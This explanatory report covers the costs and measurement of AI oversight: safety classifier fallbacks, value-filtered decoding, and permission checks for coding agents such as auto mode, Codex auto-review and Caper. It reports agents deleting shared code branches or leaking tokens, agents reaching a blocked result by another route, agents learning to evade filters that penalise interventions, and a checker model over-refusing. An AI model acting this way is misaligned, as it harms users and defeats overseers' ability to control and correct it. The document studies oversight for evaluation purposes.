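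Anthropic measured an 85 percent drop in biology-related fallbacks, but this relative figure doesn't show how often biology users still met a fallback. Some of the original fallbacks may also have been correct. The update probably made the classifier more accurate, since Anthropic retrained it on finer distinctions. But moving the threshold alone would also reduce fallbacks, and the classifier would then miss more of the requests it should catch. Anthropic reports only that the new classifier still "generally" caught both harmful requests and advanced research with possible harmful uses, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from better accuracy and how much from a different threshold.

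Users also lose less from each fallback if the substitute model is better. Biology requests now fall back to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, but requests about offensive cybersecurity still fall back to Opus 4.8.

The arrangement has continued through two newer versions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 became generally available in September at the same base price as Fable 5, while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on November 9, again describes the two as the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so customers pay no visible surcharge for the classifiers.

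Anthropic's current guidance for Fable 5.2 describes fallback rates in words rather than numbers. Users should expect "high fallback rates" on cybersecurity work, even though the model can help with routine tasks. A "large fraction" of biology requests that could serve both good and harmful purposes also fall back, including requests about virology, toxicology and drug design. Anthropic still doesn't recommend Fable for professional biology research. Organisations doing such work can have fewer requests blocked by using Mythos, but they must apply for access and prove who they are.

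### A limit on needless interventions

Anthropic's classifiers either withhold an answer or leave it unchanged. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a method that intervenes in the model's choice of each token. An operator can set a maximum rate of interventions on answers that would have ended safely anyway.

At each step, let V be the probability that the finished answer will be safe, given the request, the text so far and the proposed next token. The filter permits a token only if V is at least a threshold c. Like the masking that Krasowski and colleagues describe for robots, it preserves the relative probabilities of the options it permits.

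Suppose a model would produce 900 safe answers and 100 unsafe ones without the filter, and c is 0.5. Once V falls below 0.5, an answer has a less than even chance of ending safely, so at least half of the answers that reach this point should end up unsafe. There are only 100 unsafe answers, so at most 100 safe ones can reach it. The filter therefore interferes with at most 100 of the 900 safe answers, or 11 percent.

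The same reasoning works for any threshold. If p is the probability that the unfiltered model answers safely, then

needless intervention rate ≤ (c ÷ (1 − c)) × ((1 − p) ÷ p)

Einbinder and colleagues prove a more general version in which p can vary between requests. In the example, lowering c to 0.2 reduces the maximum from 11 percent to 3 percent, while raising it to 0.8 increases it to 44 percent. If the unfiltered model is safe 99 percent of the time, the maximum at c = 0.5 is 1 percent, so a model that is already safe receives few needless corrections.

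They also prove that the filter never makes a safe answer less likely. Both proofs require exact values of V, which nobody has, so in practice a small neural network estimates V from the model's internal activity. The researchers restore the limit on needless interventions by adjusting c on a separate set of safe answers from the same model until the rate is at most α, a target the operator chooses. This works only if later requests resemble the ones that produced those answers.

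The practical version also can't guarantee that every token clears the threshold. It draws several candidates for the next token and uses the first one that does. If none does, it uses the candidate with the highest estimated V, so an unsafe answer can still get through.

### What the filter achieved

Einbinder and colleagues tested the method on three small open models and three collections of requests, and compared it with other methods that steer a model's choice of tokens towards safety. The rate of needless interventions stayed close to the target in every setting. The filtered answers stayed closest to the original model's answers, and at similar levels of safety they were at least about as helpful as those from the other methods.

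One comparison that gives exact safety rates is against controlled decoding, which raises or lowers each token's probability according to its estimated safety instead of ruling some tokens out.

| Requests | Safe answers, no filter | Controlled decoding | Value filter | Filter's target for needless interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% | 45% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% | 85% |
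| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% | 65% |

The value filter made the models considerably safer, but its settings let it alter between 45 and 85 percent of the answers that would have been safe without it. Its lead over controlled decoding is clearly larger than the sampling error only on PKU-SafeRLHF. The researchers also ran controlled decoding at the weakest of the five settings they used elsewhere, so a stronger setting might have narrowed the gap.

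Needless interventions by the value filter do less harm than their frequency suggests, because each may change only a few words, whereas some classifiers withhold the whole answer. On answers that were already safe, the value filter didn't significantly reduce helpfulness, but the rival methods did. As with robots, though, even rare interventions can do serious harm, since one changed word could break a line of code.

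The same language model labelled the training examples and judged the final answers. The filter may have learned to reproduce that model's safety judgments, including its mistakes, so human judges might find a smaller improvement. The comparison between methods is fairer, because the other methods used the same estimates of V.

### Classifiers and safety training on the same model

Sharma and colleagues tested one Claude model with safety training alone and again with classifiers added. The model refused 14 percent of a set of disguised requests for chemical weapons information with training alone, and more than 95 percent with the classifiers. The extra 0.38 percentage points of refusals came with a large gain in safety, but the test didn't measure how much usefulness the model would have lost if Anthropic had tried to reach 95 percent by further training.

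Over-refusal rates from other studies of safety-trained models can't fill that gap, because those studies used tests designed to provoke needless refusals, whereas Sharma and colleagues sampled ordinary conversations.

A tester with access to both Fable and Mythos could measure how much less helpful the classifiers make the model by asking both versions the same harmless biology questions and comparing the answers. But both versions have had the same safety training, so the comparison wouldn't show how much less helpful that training makes them.

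A direct comparison would start with two copies of a model that has had no safety training. Researchers would train one copy to refuse harmful requests, put a classifier on the other, and compare the two at the same level of safety. Anthropic's two papers don't include such a test, and neither does the study by Einbinder and colleagues, which compared the filter only with other decoding methods.

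## What does checking every action cost an AI agent and its user?

If a person has to approve every action, an AI agent keeps stopping to wait, and the person soon stops reading the requests closely. Having a classifier check the actions instead removes most of the waiting. One classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than people did in its developer's own test, but it missed most of the unauthorised actions in an outside test with ambiguous instructions. Running an agent with no checks avoids the waiting and reviewing, but the agent may delete something important.

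### Three ways to supervise a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model that does software work by itself, reading and editing files and running shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both offer three levels of supervision: a person approves the actions, a classifier decides, or nothing is checked. Claude Code originally asked by default before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

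Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, break down 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted area that limits what the agent can damage, and needed no approval. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have made the agent wait for the user to answer. With automatic review, a second model approved 713 of them and denied 7. The agent found a safer route after 4 denials and asked the user after the other 3.

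If each stop takes the user one minute, manual approval takes 12 hours of the user's time per 10,000 actions, and automatic review takes 3 minutes. Automatic review also delays the agent. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured a median of 3.2 seconds per check for its own reviewer, Caper. At that speed, 720 checks would take 38 minutes, but the user could do something else in the meantime.

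One minute per stop may be too low an estimate, because users often aren't at the screen when the agent asks. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) covers 35,037 real coding sessions. In the median session, the agent was working only 20 percent of the time, and most pauses lasted between 1 and 10 minutes. In *TraceLab* (2026), waiting for a person took up 92.3 percent of session time, or 64.3 percent with each pause capped at an hour. Both papers include pauses in which the user was planning the next request or had gone home, so approvals account for an unknown share of the waiting. Vorwerck (2026) measures interruptions more directly, reporting in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions with a classifier as the default than it did before.

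Agents that run without checks can cause accidents. Anthropic keeps a log of them, and its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists three. One agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of code, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter the structure of a live database. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent run everything without asking. Such reports can't show how common accidents are, because people don't report the runs in which nothing goes wrong.

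Wu, Chen and colleagues tested an agent on 682 tasks in which the obvious approach does some harm, such as leaking a password. Without checks, the agent caused harm in 19.7 percent of tasks and finished 57.4 percent safely. With Caper checking each command, it caused harm in 6.7 percent and finished 48.6 percent safely. The checks therefore lowered the rate of harm by 13.0 percentage points and the rate of safe completion by 8.8 points. Both effects should be smaller in ordinary work, where the obvious approach is harmful far less often.

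### How approval prompts wear people down

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands in these prompts are harmless, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. But users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval. This suggests that they read plans more closely, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

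Many users turn the prompts off, so for them the realistic alternative to a classifier is no check at all. By June 2026, about 48 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that let almost any shell command run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all checks off. Trębacz and colleagues found similar habits at OpenAI, including a settings file that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no restrictions.

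*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Reviewing the code doesn't make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code. Many of the developers reported a lighter workload overall but found supervision mentally demanding. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approvals may come from fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than from growing trust.

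The prompts are often hard to judge. A request to run a setup script looks routine, for example, but the script can contain anything. In 31 of the 290 accident reports, the user had seen a command but not what it would do to the files.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode is Anthropic's replacement for the prompts. The company made it the default on several plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. It handles each action as follows:

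1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run at once. So do actions that the user has specifically allowed. Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once. Anthropic's reasoning is that users can review these edits through version control, which keeps the earlier versions.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. The classifier is a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't get the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something. It doesn't get the contents of files or web pages either, because an attacker could hide instructions there.
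4. In the first stage, the classifier answers with a single token, block or allow, under instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is allow, the action runs.
5. If the answer is block, the classifier reads the same text again and reasons in writing before it decides. This second stage reuses most of the first stage's computation.
6. If the second answer is also block, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in one session, the agent stops and asks the user. If it is running unattended, the session ends.

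The design resembles the cascade that Anthropic uses to screen chat traffic, and the error rates show why it needs both stages.

| Test | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 invented attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

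The second stage removes about 95 percent of the first stage's false blocks, but it also releases about 11 percent of the dangerous actions that the first stage had caught.

The 17 percent comes from 9 misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The sample also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because the cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later.

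In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but treated weak evidence as permission. One user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of code changes submitted for others to merge). The classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement over no checks but "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

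### Why a block costs less when the agent can try another way

If every block ended the session, a false block rate of 0.4 percent would needlessly end about 55 percent of sessions with 200 checked actions (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰). If the agent can try something else, the same session has an average of 0.8 false blocks and, at 20 seconds per retry, loses an average of 16 seconds of work. In the override formula, the intervention rate ρ is the same in both cases, but L, the value lost per override, shrinks from the rest of the session to a single retry.

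When Codex was denied an action at OpenAI, it found an acceptable alternative more than half the time. The remaining denials interrupted the user.

A retry can also defeat the purpose of the block. A different method is welcome if the user objected only to the first method, but if the user objected to the result, an agent that still reaches it has ignored the refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that this behaviour can feel like overreach. Trębacz and colleagues monitor for attempts to game the reviewer and, like Anthropic, stop the agent after repeated denials.

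### The planted-command study

Anthropic's August 2026 article describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers recruited by a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At one point in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

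The testers stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0 percent. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it would have allowed. Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 89.6 percent, only slightly more than auto mode alone.

The testers also stopped a smaller share of the dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, falling from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the natural explanation, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been hastier than the others from the start.

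This is strong evidence that people miss a rare danger among routine prompts, but developers at their own jobs would probably catch more than 13.6 percent, since the testers had no code of their own to lose. The commands were also plainly dangerous, which made them easier for a classifier to catch. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent, and Anthropic doesn't report false blocks for the testers or the classifier in this experiment. However, the 0.4 percent rate on real traffic makes it unlikely that the classifier scored well by blocking too much.

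People do much better when unwanted actions are common and clearly described. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions. Participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6 percent of those seven. In a second group, a model allowed 8 of the 18 actions automatically and referred the rest, including all seven unwanted ones, to the participant. That group blocked 53.9 percent, a small difference given groups of only 34 and 44 people.

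The referrals cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10 but reduced the time spent only from 142 to 120 seconds. People took about 8 seconds per prompt in the first group and 12 in the second, probably because the model had removed the easy decisions and left the hard ones. The share of prompts removed therefore overstates the share of effort saved.

### Harm and output in real use

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and some choose manual approval for their riskiest work. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who turns off auto mode and checks each action by hand whenever he works on live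 infrastructure. Manual sessions might therefore contain more serious harm even if both methods were equally safe.

Self-selection also affects Anthropic's productivity figure. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users ship about 25 percent more pull requests. Auto mode plausibly causes some of the difference. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro told Vorwerck that he left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three pull requests in the morning. But developers who already produce a lot of code have the most to gain from fewer prompts, so they may be the first to switch. Teams with many small, routine tasks may also find auto mode more useful and open more pull requests even without it. Assigning auto mode at random would separate these explanations. The count also doesn't measure the size or quality of the changes.

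### AmPermBench and ambiguous instructions

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the least favourable results for auto mode. The researchers, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, built AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel jobs on a shared cluster, restart services or delete stored files. Many are deliberately vague, such as a remark that a stale job "could use attention". For each request, an answer key lists what the agent may touch.

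The researchers ran the requests through Claude Code in auto mode, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. A second model then compared each of the 253 actions that changed something with the answer key. A person who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with 44.

| Actions | Unsafe: blocked | Unsafe: missed | Safe: allowed | Safe: blocked | Miss rate | False block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 27 | 115 | 89 | 22 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
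| 160 that the classifier checked | 27 | 64 | 47 | 22 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| 93 exempt file edits | 0 | 51 | 42 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

The last row shows a gap in the exemption for project files. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored object, it often edited the file that listed the objects, which had the same effect. Auto mode allowed every such edit because the file was inside the project folder.

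Despite these error rates, checking didn't reduce the number of tasks completed safely. The same model completed 38 of the 128 tasks safely with no checks and 42 with auto mode. The gain came from service restarts, where the classifier stopped the agent from restarting services without permission. Each request ran only once per mode, so the four-task difference could be chance.

### Why one classifier gets such different scores

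A miss rate depends on which dangerous actions are in the test. A hypothetical classifier that misses 10 percent of clear dangers and 80 percent of ambiguous ones would miss 17 percent overall if one dangerous action in ten were ambiguous (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 80), and 80 percent if all of them were. Real tests of auto mode show a similar pattern. It missed 11 percent of the clearly dangerous planted commands, 17 percent of the real cases and 81 percent of the unsafe actions in AmPermBench.

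False block rates vary for a similar reason. Most real actions are routine steps that don't look dangerous, but the safe actions in AmPermBench are deletions, cancellations and restarts, often next to a forbidden target. For requests involving high-impact systems, such as live services instead of test ones, the false block rate rose from 9.2 to 34.8 percent, while the miss rate fell only from 88.1 to 74.7 percent. The agent also retried some blocked restarts one at a time, and each new block counted as another error.

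Many of the misses also involve rules the classifier could not have known. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, reran AmPermBench in November 2026 on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The three checkers missed 54, 93 and 80 percent of the unauthorised actions, respectively. But 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a request to delete old experiment files might not mention that colleagues' files were off limits. Ji and colleagues describe their answer key as a mechanical application of the request, so the two papers disagree about how far the request determines which actions are authorised.

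Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request with the missing rule and resubmitted the same actions.

| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, rule stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

(The checkers' answers vary between runs, which is why Claude Code's miss rate on the original requests is 67 percent here and 54 percent in the first run.)

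Both kinds of error fell, which moving a threshold can't achieve. The agents also improved. In 384 complete reruns with the rules stated, no agent attempted an unauthorised action, and the share of tasks Claude Code finished correctly rose from 25 to 94 percent. These are best-case results, because the rules came from the answer key. Real users would have to think of the rules themselves, and they may not want to. When Yan asked a third group to write standing rules in advance, they chose "ask me each time" for 114 of 140 rules.

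A more capable checker helped much less. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's checker with Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because Opus refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, so false blocks on a separate set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134.

Some commands are impossible to judge from their text. The same cleanup command can delete temporary files in one project and the entire source code in another, depending on a script that it calls. Caper therefore runs each command in a sandbox, examines what changed, and undoes the changes if it blocks the command. Wu, Chen and colleagues tested it on 102 tasks with a hidden danger and 102 copies that had the same command but a harmless script. A version of Caper's reviewer that was given only the conversation and the command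 blocked 61.8 percent of the harmless copies, and 17.6 percent of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. With the observed effects, those rates fell to 1.0 percent and 7.8 percent.

On the 682 tasks, the extra information raised the price of model calls only from 1.7 to 1.9 cents per task, and the sandbox added about half a second to each allowed command. But undoing a command can't recall data that has already left the computer, so Caper has to run commands with the network off, and many programming tasks need the network.

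## What does an intervention rate measure?

An intervention rate measures how often a filter or a person steps in. It depends on the checker and the tasks as much as on the supervised system. A low rate can mean that the system is safe, or that the checker misses most of what it should stop. A sudden change in the rate under fixed conditions is still a useful warning that something is different. But to judge whether a system is safe, overseers also need to know how many unsafe actions got through.

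### Four influences on one number

Let u be the share of an agent's actions that are unsafe, c the share of those that the checker catches, and f the share of harmless actions that it blocks by mistake. The intervention rate then has the same formula as a guardrail classifier's flag rate:

R = cu + f(1 − u)

Epidemiologists use the same equation for imperfect medical tests, as Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. For them, R is the share of people who test positive and u is the share who have the disease.

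The fourth influence is the kind of work, because u, c and f all vary with the task. Suppose a checker stops 0.1 percent of an agent's actions on test code and 5 percent of its actions on live servers. If a tenth of the agent's actions are on live servers, the overall rate is 0.59 percent. If a fifth are, the rate is 1.08 percent, even though neither the agent nor the checker has changed.

Two agents can have the same rate for very different reasons. Suppose each takes 10,000 actions.

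| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions proposed | 20 | 180 |
| Unsafe actions caught | 18 | 90 |
| False blocks | 82 | 10 |
| Total interventions | 100 | 100 |
| Intervention rate | 1% | 1% |
| Misses | 2 | 90 |

Agent A rarely proposes anything unsafe, but its checker is oversensitive. Agent B proposes nine times as many unsafe actions, and its checker misses half of them, so 45 times as many unsafe actions get through as with Agent A.

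An evaluator who knows c and f can work backwards to the share of unsafe proposals:

u = (R − f) ÷ (c − f)

For Agent A, c is 90 percent and f is 0.82 percent, so the formula gives the correct answer of 20 unsafe actions in 10,000. But when unsafe actions are rare, a small error in f can make the estimate badly wrong. If the evaluator assumed f was 0.5 percent, the formula would give 56 unsafe actions, and at 1.1 percent it would give a negative number.

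Edwards and colleagues face the same problem in a survey of 225 pregnant women, 12 of whom tested positive for HIV. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimated infection rate from 5.3 to 2.4 percent, but the corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty arises because the study that measured the test's false positives included only 32 uninfected people.

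### What counts as an intervention

The rate also depends on the unit. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) defines one rate as the share of runs in which a person intervenes, and another as the number of interventions per step. If each step has an independent 0.1 percent chance of intervention, people interrupt about 10 percent of 100-step runs and 63 percent of 1,000-step runs. An agent that takes on longer tasks therefore looks worse on the per-run rate even though its per-step rate hasn't changed.

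Reviewers may also disagree about what is unsafe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and classify 125 actions by a coding agent, most of them deliberately hard to judge. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the "cautious" one called 45. If each reviewer stopped the rest, their intervention rates on the same actions would be 30 and 64 percent. Real people might disagree more or less than these simulated reviewers.

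Many interventions have nothing to do with safety. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sorts 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by cause. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent). They also interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent), or because they already had enough help to continue alone (7 percent).

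In the same study, people with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted Claude in 5 percent of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9 percent. Experienced users also let Claude run without any approvals about twice as often. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of approving each step. If so, the higher interruption rate reflects a different style of supervision rather than a worse agent.

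Separating interventions by cause can reverse a ranking of methods. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) compares methods of dosing insulin for type 1 diabetes, all with the same shield. The paper's own method, MINT, triggered the shield on 81.2 percent of steps, more than any other method. But the part of the shield that stops infeasible proposals acted on only 13.7 percent of MINT's steps, compared with 50.6 and 59.1 percent for two other methods. MINT's total was high because it is designed to hit a cap.

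### Necessary and unnecessary interventions

*Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) calls an intervention necessary if it prevents a violation of the safety rules, and unnecessary if no violation would have happened without it. The paper's method, Aegis, builds shields for neural-network controllers. Shi, He and colleagues tested it on eight simulated systems, including a quadcopter, a pole balanced on a cart and a line of four cars.

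Each Aegis shield contains a simple backup controller verified as safe. If the neural network's command differs from the backup's by more than a threshold, the shield uses the backup's command instead. A search procedure chooses the threshold that best combines few violations with a high share of necessary interventions.

An average of 79 in 1,000 runs broke a safety rule without a shield, and none did with Aegis or an older shield called VRL. Aegis intervened an average of 313 times per 1,000 runs and VRL 473 times, and the share of necessary interventions was 10.2 percent higher with Aegis. The lower count is an improvement here because both shields controlled the same systems and prevented every violation.

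Comparing intervention counts between systems is misleading. The quadcopter broke the rules in 182 of 1,000 unshielded runs, and Aegis intervened 232 times. One version of the cart broke them in 47 runs but needed 1,133 interventions. Judged by interventions, the cart looks about five times as dangerous as the quadcopter, but it broke the rules in about a quarter as many runs.

More interventions can come with less safety. When Shi and colleagues replaced the chosen thresholds with random ones, the average rose to 642 interventions, and 117 runs in 1,000 broke a rule. Without any interventions, about 79 would have, so some of the interventions probably caused violations.

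The number of interventions is also a poor guide to lost performance. In the cruise-control test, fewer interventions came with a larger loss. Aegis intervened only about once every three runs, but the systems' average settling time rose from 13.3 to 23.6 steps.

### Judging what would have happened

In a simulator, an evaluator can copy the state just before an intervention, let the blocked action go ahead in the copy, and see whether a violation follows. If the simulation includes chance events, the evaluator can repeat this many times to estimate the probability of a violation.

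Whether a correction counts as necessary depends on whether the filter stays on in the copy. Suppose the parcel robot is 50 centimetres from the stairwell, moving at 0.7 metres per second, and a cautious filter brakes it. The robot needs only about 25 centimetres to stop. If the evaluator skips this one correction but leaves the filter on, the filter brakes a moment later and the robot is safe, so the correction counts as unnecessary. If the evaluator removes the filter, the robot may drive over the edge, and the same correction then counts as necessary.

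Each correction also puts the system on a new path, which may avoid some later dangers and meet others. Shi and colleagues note that the number of necessary interventions doesn't always equal the number of violations without a shield. Adding up the violations that each intervention prevented therefore doesn't give the harm that an unshielded system would have caused.

The comparison is easier for text that nobody will act on. Einbinder and colleagues could let the original model finish its answer and check whether it was safe.

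When a checker blocks a command in deployment, nobody observes what would have happened if the command had run. A database it would have deleted might have had a backup, for example, but nobody will run the command to find out. The agent then tries something else or the user changes the request, so the original situation no longer exists. Experts can judge the blocked command from the logs, but they have no real outcome to compare with their judgment. A sandbox like Caper's can show a command's immediate effects, but not whether a colleague would have noticed the mistake and repaired it.

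Companies nevertheless cite raw rates as evidence. Anthropic reports that auto mode's classifier blocked at least one action in about 10 percent of sessions at Gusto, and calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". The rate supports neither part of that claim, because it would be the same whether all the blocks were necessary or all were mistaken.

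### When the rate becomes a target

An operator can lower the intervention rate without making anything safer, most easily by loosening the threshold. Suppose a looser threshold reduces Agent A's false blocks from 82 to 20 and the number of unsafe actions caught from 18 to 10. The intervention rate falls from 1 percent to 0.3 percent, while the number of missed unsafe actions rises from 2 to 10.

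*CORA* (2026), a paper on agents that operate phone apps, defines an "over-intervention rate" as the share of steps on which the system calls its diagnostic module, and treats lower as better. Even justified calls raise the rate, so a system could get a perfect score by never calling the module. *CORA* partly guards against this with a second score, which measures whether the system chose the right response on harmful steps.

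Training can also lower the rate. Wagener and colleagues prove that if every intervention carries a penalty and the filter always permits at least one action, the best policy never triggers an intervention. This is ideal if the filter detects every dangerous action. Otherwise, the agent can avoid the penalty just as well by taking dangerous actions that the filter doesn't detect. The Road Runner agent that found unrecognised ways to die did something similar. The rate falls towards zero whether the agent learns to act safely or to evade the filter. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) has a section on monitoring agents without giving them an incentive to evade the monitors.

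Human reviewers can lower the intervention rate by approving actions out of habit. Claude Code users reject 3 percent of permission prompts, which could mean that the agent is good and its users are careful, or that the agent is bad and its users aren't paying attention. The rejection rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but Anthropic found evidence of inattention when it planted commands.

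Turan simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first C reviews, then tires and becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20 percent. With C at 25, 57 percent of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer checked all 125 actions, compared with 42 percent when the reviewer checked only the riskiest 64 percent. Turan assumed this fatigue curve instead of measuring it, so the simulation shows how extra review could backfire, but not how often it does. As the simulated reviewer tires, they stop a smaller share of dangerous actions, which makes the agent look safer if people judge it by the intervention rate.

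### The case for tracking the rate

An intervention rate is easy to collect because the system's logs already contain it and nobody has to label any actions. It is also available continuously, whereas an audit may take days. It directly measures part of the burden of oversight, such as how often users have to stop and how many reviewers a company needs.

A sudden change in the intervention rate is a useful warning if the checker, the threshold and the mix of work have stayed the same. Suppose each agent in the earlier example takes 10,000 actions a day, with an average of 100 interventions. If interventions are independent, the daily count will vary by chance but stay between about 80 and 120 on most days. If Agent A began to propose 60 unsafe actions a day instead of 20, the count would rise to about 136.

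A fall in the number of interventions can be as serious as a rise. If Agent B's checker began to catch 30 percent of unsafe actions instead of 50 percent, the count would drop to 64, and someone who only watched for increases would mistake this for an improvement. A smaller decline in the catch rate, to 45 percent, would lower the count to 91 and probably go unnoticed for days. Real interventions also come in clusters, because a blocked agent often tries again, so the count's normal range is wider than in this example.

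A rise in the intervention rate doesn't show whether a system has changed for the worse. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, trained a simulated vehicle to reach a goal among ten obstacles, then changed its weight, brakes and motor. With weaker brakes, the vehicle hit obstacles because the shield's calculations still used the old braking distance. Updating the shield stopped the collisions but made it intervene more often. A lighter vehicle or a stronger motor also raised the intervention rate, but the vehicle still reached its goal about as often as before or more often.

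Intervention rates are easier to compare if evaluators hold reliability constant. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76 percent reliability, one needed 39.2 percent human review and the other 29.6 percent. Their accuracy scores alone would not have shown this difference in how much supervision they needed.

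### What to report with the rate

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that evaluations of human oversight should measure detection, intervention quality, time, mental load and recovery from errors. The catch rate is usually the most important missing number for a filter or a reviewer.

Planted test cases measure the catch rate directly, because the evaluator knows which actions are dangerous. But developers can tune a checker to the cases they have seen, so when the safety company Apollo Research inserted invented attacks into real coding sessions, it kept one set hidden from Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode, the classifier caught about half of the hidden attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. Across the hidden and shared sets, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic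 warns that 7 percent is not the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

Operators should also report rates by type of task. Suppose the intervention rate for the agent that works on test code and live servers falls from 0.1 to 0.08 percent on test code and from 5 to 4 percent on live servers. If live servers grow from a tenth of its work to a fifth, its overall rate still rises from 0.59 to 0.86 percent. Supervision also varies with the task. In Anthropic's study of agents that use its API, people were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones. An agent that moves to harder work might have fewer interventions simply because people check less of its work.

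Severity weights separate minor harms, such as a lost scratch file, from serious ones, such as a leaked password. Anthropic graded the harm in flagged coding sessions from 0 to 10. A score of 0 meant a fully reversible action on the user's own files, 7 meant harm such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to the whole company. Anthropic used a second scale to record how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

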